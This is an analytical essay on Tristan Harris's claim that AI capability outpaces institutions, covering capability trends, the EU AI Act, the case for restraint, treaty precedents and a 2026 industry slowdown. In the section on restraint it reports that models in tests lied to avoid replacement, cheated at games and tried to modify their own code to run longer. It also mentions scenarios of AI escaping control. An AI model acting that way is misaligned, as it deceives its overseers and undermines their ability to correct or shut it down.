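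The dialogue would let people choose whether to take part, without the selection process that made Taiwan's 2024 assembly persuasive. A view shared by 96% of participants may therefore have much less support among the public. The plan to rewrite laws is difficult for a different reason: deciding which laws "don't matter anymore" is a political choice. A rule that seems unnecessary to a developer may be the only protection a tenant or a patient has. Harris doubted that faster governance would be enough and said that we would probably need to slow the technology down as well.

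### Is the upper line exponential?

Recent evidence on capability comes from OpenAI, which in November 2026 published how well 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predict text from its own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR. Log-perplexity, in natural logarithms, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the correct next piece of text therefore rose by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

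That is a real acceleration in one measure at one company. It isn't clearly exponential, since a bend between two straight lines could have a one-off cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR note of 5 December on why two broader indexes of capability, ECI and MCI, show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output, which a test of raw prediction would miss.

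Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A model could therefore become much more useful, or more dangerous, while its loss stayed flat.

Measures of finished models also show rapid progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly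 and also getting harder to measure. This supports Harris's argument, because institutions can hardly keep up with something that specialists are struggling to track.

Harris's comparison with recursively self-improving AI also raises the question of whether AI already speeds up its own development. In October, Google DeepMind reported that it did not, at least not significantly, in findings that accompanied Google's safety and security report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible if AI's help keeps progress steady as research gets harder. Where they conflict, the October finding deserves more weight than a remark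 in an interview.

AI capability is rising fast, and on several measures the rise has sped up, though by how much depends heavily on the measure. None of these measures tracks the complexity of consequences, which Harris's upper line is supposed to show.

### How fast do the rules move?

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious test of the lower line. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The draft classified AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and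 credit scoring, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

The first duties on general-purpose models came 51 months after the proposal. In that period, capability would have grown about 360-fold with the illustrative doubling time of six months, and about 19-fold with a doubling time of twelve months. Both figures are hypothetical, but the difference between them shows how much any claim about the size of the gap depends on the doubling time, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

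The timetable mostly supports Harris, but European legislators did notice that the technology had changed and rewrote the bill before passing it. Much of the delay has come after the text was finished, while standards bodies, companies and national authorities prepared to apply it. AI that drafts laws faster would do little to shorten that delay.

Governments can also act very quickly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer within hours. Weyl and colleagues present the episode as a sign that capability has outrun institutions. They are right even though the order had a very short T, because Harris does not mean this kind of speed by wisdom.

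### Can institutions keep up?

Amodei shares Harris's diagnosis almost completely. He compares the political system to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he worries that policymakers' current steps are at least a year behind. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while the risks were still unclear. Amodei now wants regulation closer to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

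Amodei runs one of the companies raising the upper line, and apart from the power to block releases, his plan works mainly on the lower one. He also sees a harm that Harris seldom dwells on. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory pipelines, and if AI produces many more good candidates, slow institutions will delay cures. Weyl and colleagues object that the essay lists areas that need reimagining without examining what that would require. Their precedents include the Progressive Era reforms and the Bretton Woods conference, where 44 nations redesigned the world's financial system. These show that institutions can adapt to upheaval, but industrialisation and electrification each took decades of investment.

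The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions may well have decades to adapt. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and adopting those products. Methods may improve very quickly, but adoption depends on how fast people and organisations change their habits, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. On this view, Harris is wrong to measure the gap by advances in AI methods, because society has to cope with AI as people actually use it, and that use grows much more slowly.

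In November 2025 they set limits on the argument in a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that if companies developed and deployed such a system in the near future, it would not be normal at all.

The dispute is largely about whether AI can do harm before it is widely adopted. In jobs, schools and courts it mostly can't, and there Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument. But some capabilities are dangerous even when few people have them. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability, he says, could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. An attacker could use such a model against a hospital that hasn't reorganised its work around one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply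 that defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first. That is plausible for software but, as Amodei notes, less so for biology, where attackers have a strong advantage.

Both sides assume that institutions will stay roughly as capable as they are now, but the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in a draft paper, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, that the design of AI systems is fundamentally incompatible with the rule of law, universities and a free press. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, they think AI damages institutions even when it works exactly as intended, because it erodes the expertise, decision-making structures and human connection that give institutions their legitimacy. If they are right, AI widens the gap by weakening institutions as well as by making technology more powerful. Harris described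 a similar spiral in 2023, in which technology breaks shared reality, a divided public rejects any attempt at regulation, and technology stays unregulated.

Hartzog and Silbey's argument is awkward for self-improving governance, which would put AI inside the institutions it is supposed to rescue. But "fundamentally incompatible" is a very strong claim, and some evidence points the other way. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements of common ground for small groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the participants still argued and voted themselves, while Hartzog and Silbey worry about institutions that hand those jobs to AI.

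## The call for restraint, 2025 and 2026

Harris doubted that institutions could speed up enough, so he also needed a case for holding the technology back. He makes that case at length in *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the text of a TED talk he gave in Vancouver that April.

In the talk, Harris distinguished what a technology makes possible from what its incentives make probable. To work out AI's probable future, he asked who would hold its power and drew two axes. Along the "Let It Rip" axis, developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and 16-year-old gets access. He expected this to end in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more fraud, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous new uses of biology. Along the "Lock It Down" axis, governments confine advanced AI to a few trusted companies or to the state, which he expected to end in dystopia, with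 extreme concentrations of wealth and power and constant surveillance.

Harris's narrow path runs between chaos and dystopia, with power matched by responsibility at every level. This is more a condition for good policy than a policy itself, and he has not shown that anything meets it. On Modern Wisdom in April 2026, according to The Singju Post's transcript, the host Chris Williamson raised a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If anyone could make an atomic bomb by microwaving sand, perhaps only total surveillance could prevent disaster, and there would be no path between chaos and dystopia. Harris replied that people can find such a path only if they commit to looking for it, which is a reason to look but doesn't show that the path exists.

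Both axes also rest on the assumption that people can control AI. Harris told the TED audience that this was already in doubt, because models in tests had lied to avoid replacement, cheated at games they were losing and tried to modify their own code to run longer.

### Restraint as part of wisdom

Near the end of the talk, Harris claimed that no spiritual tradition defines wisdom without restraint. On The Great Simplification in March 2026, he credited the idea to his friend Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes about risks to civilisation. He also strengthened the claim, calling restraint "the central value" of wisdom.

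The weaker version is plausible. Buddhist precepts, Greek writing on temperance and the Book of Proverbs all encourage self-control. But Proverbs also tells readers not to withhold good when they have the power to do it, and a doctor who holds back a working drug is restrained without being wise. Even if wisdom always involves restraint, a company cannot decide from that whether to release a particular model.

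Harris explained the connection between wisdom and restraint better in his 2026 interviews. On Modern Wisdom, he described intelligence as finding the shortest path to a goal, and wisdom as asking which designs lead to better outcomes for society. He quoted Schmachtenberger's line that nobody can have "the power of gods without the wisdom, love, and prudence of gods". His example on The Great Simplification was a young engineer who adjusts a news feed while thinking about three dimensions of life but affects twenty, including attention, identity and relationships. The numbers are only illustrative, but someone who can't see most of the effects of a change has a good reason to make it slowly or make a smaller one.

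### Difficult, not inevitable

Harris thinks the AI race continues largely because the people in it believe it is inevitable. Each developer reasons that if it doesn't build a system, someone else will. He asked the TED audience whether the laws of physics would push AI into society if nobody on Earth wanted it. They wouldn't, so he prefers the word "difficult" to "inevitable", because it leaves room to try something else.

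Harris's proposed solution is common knowledge, which means that everyone sees the danger, knows that everyone else sees it, and knows that the others know this too. He said coordination would then be the rational choice. Whether that is true depends on what the competitors believe. In a simple game that illustrates this, two labs each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers are hypothetical and give the value of each outcome to one lab.

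| The lab's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if it expects the winner to control AI | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it fears the winner may lose control | 2 | 1 |

A lab that expects the winner to control AI does better by racing, whatever its rival does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and common knowledge doesn't solve it. A lab that fears losing control prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so the lab should hold back when *q* is more than one half. Common knowledge could be enough to make this lab hold back, because it raises *q*.

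Harris described an even more favourable case in October 2026, in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026). He said the race changes once people are more afraid of everyone losing than of losing to a rival. In the table, a race between the two labs would then be worth less than 0, and each would hold back even if it expected the other to race. But a rival racing alone might also lose control, so the lab that held back would not be safe either.

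Harris's account of Anthropic suggests that fear is not enough to make a lab slow down. He thinks Amodei is sincerely worried but keeps racing because he believes someone less trustworthy would otherwise lead. People at AI companies, Anthropic in particular, have told Harris that policymakers listen more to labs that are further ahead in the race.

His model for creating common knowledge is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear war and its effects on people in Kansas. On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, he and Aza Raskin said AI needed a film like it, and hoped that *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary in which Harris appears, would be that film. In his telling, Americans and then Soviet citizens saw *The Day After*, each side knew that the other had seen it, and this helped bring about the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev. But the summit took place in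 October 1986, and Soviet television first showed the film in 1987, so it cannot have given the two countries common knowledge before they met. It may still have influenced Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

### Three precedents

Harris offered the TED audience three cases in which countries had stopped something that looked inevitable.

Harris said countries signed the nuclear test ban treaty once the side effects of testing were clear, and he was right about the motive. Fallout had put radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth, and existing instruments could detect explosions in the air without inspectors on the ground. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty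 and carried out hundreds more. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled by the mid-1980s. The treaty removed the most visible harm of the arms race but didn't stop the race. An AI agreement could easily do the same, for instance by banning deepfakes while laboratories keep building more powerful models.

Harris said that "even the US and China coordinated" to prevent research on heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that is passed on to later generations. This overstates what happened, because the two governments acted separately and laboratory research on embryos continues in both countries. The two countries' scientific academies did hold a summit with Britain's Royal Society in 2015, and its organisers called it irresponsible to create edited babies before the method was safe and society broadly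 agreed. Since December 2015 Congress has barred the American drug regulator from considering trials. China jailed He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, and later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

No one is known to have repeated He Jiankui's experiment, but in 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, set out to develop embryo editing. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive's backers included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Restraint has been fairly easy, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen embryos instead, and no country expects to lose a war by forgoing embryo editing.

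The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the real success. Countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone hole to recover around the 2060s. When atmospheric measurements showed in 2018 that someone was producing a banned gas again, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. It helped that a handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and that the largest, DuPont, had said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the phase-out.

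Harris admitted that AI is much harder than any of these cases. Refrigerators work well without the old chemicals, but a lab that gives up a more capable model has no harmless equivalent to sell. The same ability is often both useful and dangerous, as with finding flaws in software. The benefits also tend to come before the harms. Harris likes a remark by the physicist Max Tegmark that the view gets better and better right up to the edge of the cliff. But training the most powerful models still takes large clusters of specialised chips, which helps regulators because few countries can make the chips and inspectors could count them.

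### The steps he proposed, and the law

The steps Harris proposed in the talk were much more modest than his diagnosis, and he called them uncontroversial. By late 2026 each had some basis in law.

| Step | Example of a law | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict manipulative AI companions for children | Since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to remind minors that they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for suicidal users | The governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from chatbots that could foreseeably harm them |
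| Product liability | The EU's revised rules treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026 | They exempt open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |
| Protect whistleblowers | California has protected some staff of large AI developers since January 2026 | The protection mainly covers staff who manage serious safety risks |
| Act against mass surveillance | Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately | National security lies outside the EU's AI Act |

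The liability exemption matters because Harris wanted liability partly to make open-source developers more responsible. In the United States, families have pursued the same goal in court. The Center has advised on several cases involving children allegedly harmed by chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the company Character.AI proceed.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that 26 states had enacted some AI legislation, despite an executive order from President Trump aimed at limiting state rules. In March, Harris's own list of victories included a federal law against non-consensual intimate deepfakes and laws on political deepfakes in 28 states. These laws are real gains, but they govern how companies and users behave with AI. None limits how powerful a model a company may build, though Harris's argument for restraint implies such a limit.

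Harris called for public protest in November 2025 and for a "human movement" in 2026. He asked people to learn about the dangers, demand international limits on dangerous AI, write laws instead of building bunkers, and join the movement. The Center for Humane Technology describes the movement as a collective refusal of the default path. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows how broad the movement could be. Its signatories include the Center, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America.

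Harris defines membership so loosely that it is weak evidence of support for any policy. He said on Modern Wisdom that almost everyone already belongs and that turning a phone's screen grey counts, although he had dismissed that fix in 2019. Boycotts put more pressure on companies. Harris pointed to customers who left ChatGPT for Anthropic's Claude in early 2026 after the two companies took different positions in negotiations with the Pentagon.

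### Can the harms cancel the benefits?

In April 2026, Tristan Harris argued on Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense (no relation) that AI's benefits and harms are asymmetric. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that a cancer drug can't prevent an engineered pathogen, but a pathogen that wipes out humanity makes the drug irrelevant. He also argued that 15% annual economic growth means little if AI-built cyberweapons bring down the financial system.

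Sam Harris brought up a counterexample in the same conversation. Anthropic had just announced a model that could find software bugs developers had missed for decades. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to companies such as Microsoft. Attackers can't use a bug that defenders have already fixed, so in this case a benefit of AI does prevent a harm. AI-designed vaccines might do the same against a pathogen, if manufacturers could produce them in time.

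Harris's claim is therefore false as a general rule, but a narrower version holds. An unrecoverable catastrophe ends all later benefits, while no benefit makes people safe forever. If the risk of such a catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. If AI halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to about 78%, and if AI doubles the risk, it falls to about 36%. The asymmetry explains why the yearly risk matters so much, but not whether AI raises or lowers it. Anthropic's case does support Harris in another way, since defenders got their head start only because the company held the model back.

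### Rivals and the cost of delay

The usual objection to restraint is that rivals, above all China, will not stop. Harris often answers that the United States beat China to social media and came out weaker, so the race that matters is over who governs technology better. He points out that China restricts children's hours on social media and video games. This is a good argument for regulating apps at home, but it does little to show that China would slow its most advanced AI, because a government can protect children from chatbots and still race to build AI for its army.

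He also argues that neither Trump nor Xi wants an AI that no one controls, and that enemies have cooperated before when their survival was at stake. Some of his examples are weaker than he suggests. India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in peacetime, in 1960, though he says they were in a shooting war at the time. The treaty survived several later wars, but India suspended it two weeks after his TED talk. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox, but the Soviet Union also secretly developed the virus as a weapon.

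Williamson worried about that kind of cheating and asked how anyone would know if a country signed a moratorium but carried on in secret. Harris called this the hardest coordination problem humanity has ever faced. He recalled that in the 1960s J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, thought it was already too late to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Engineers and diplomats then developed satellite surveillance, seismic monitoring and international inspections, and only nine countries have the weapons today. For AI, Harris cites work on verification by the research organisation RAND and suggests monitoring data centres and using chips that report their location. He concedes that this may stop working if powerful models need much less computing in future.

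In September 2026 he added that the two superpowers might not have to act first. According to TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026), he thought other countries could force them to act, and that pressure from the public and Congress could bring the heads of the AI companies together.

The other main objection is that during a delay, people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. Harris compares the choice to the marshmallow test, in which a child who waits gets two marshmallows instead of one. The comparison works for humanity as a whole but not for a patient who dies during the wait.

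Suppose that delaying AI by a year means a million people die whom it would have saved. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay still saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 8,000. If AI could prevent nearly all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the delay would have to lower that chance by about one in 140. The more lives someone expects AI to save, the more a pause has to reduce the risk, and nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce it. Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people alive today, developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for caution.

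Williamson asked Harris whether he would pause all AI development if he could. Harris didn't want to be seen as "some kind of pause or stop person", but said he would agree with the people building AI, who, according to him, would most prefer to stop and take their time.

### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

The idea gained support in the industry that September. Fox News Radio interviewed Harris for *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI, and before Amodei called for a collective effort to slow down.

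A collective slowdown soon faced a challenge under competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit is a problem for Harris, who wants competitors to coordinate, because an agreement that makes the public safer can also deprive customers of better products. Companies would be in a stronger legal position if a law required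 all of them to slow down.

A company can also hold back alone. In October the Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This is evidence against the view that Chinese labs will never give up a capability. But the new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%. In November Moonshot published the new model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power and suitable data can now try to train the missing skill back in.

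Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

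In an interview recorded in October and released in late November, quoted in *We're At The 'Uncontrollability Point'* (2026), Harris called for a firmer limit. He wants a red line drawn before AI takes over its own development, because no one knows what would come out of a closed loop in which AI keeps improving AI. He said people at the labs believe AI could reach that point within three to 12 months. The estimate is second-hand, but if it is even roughly right, governments have far less time than they took with any of his three precedents.
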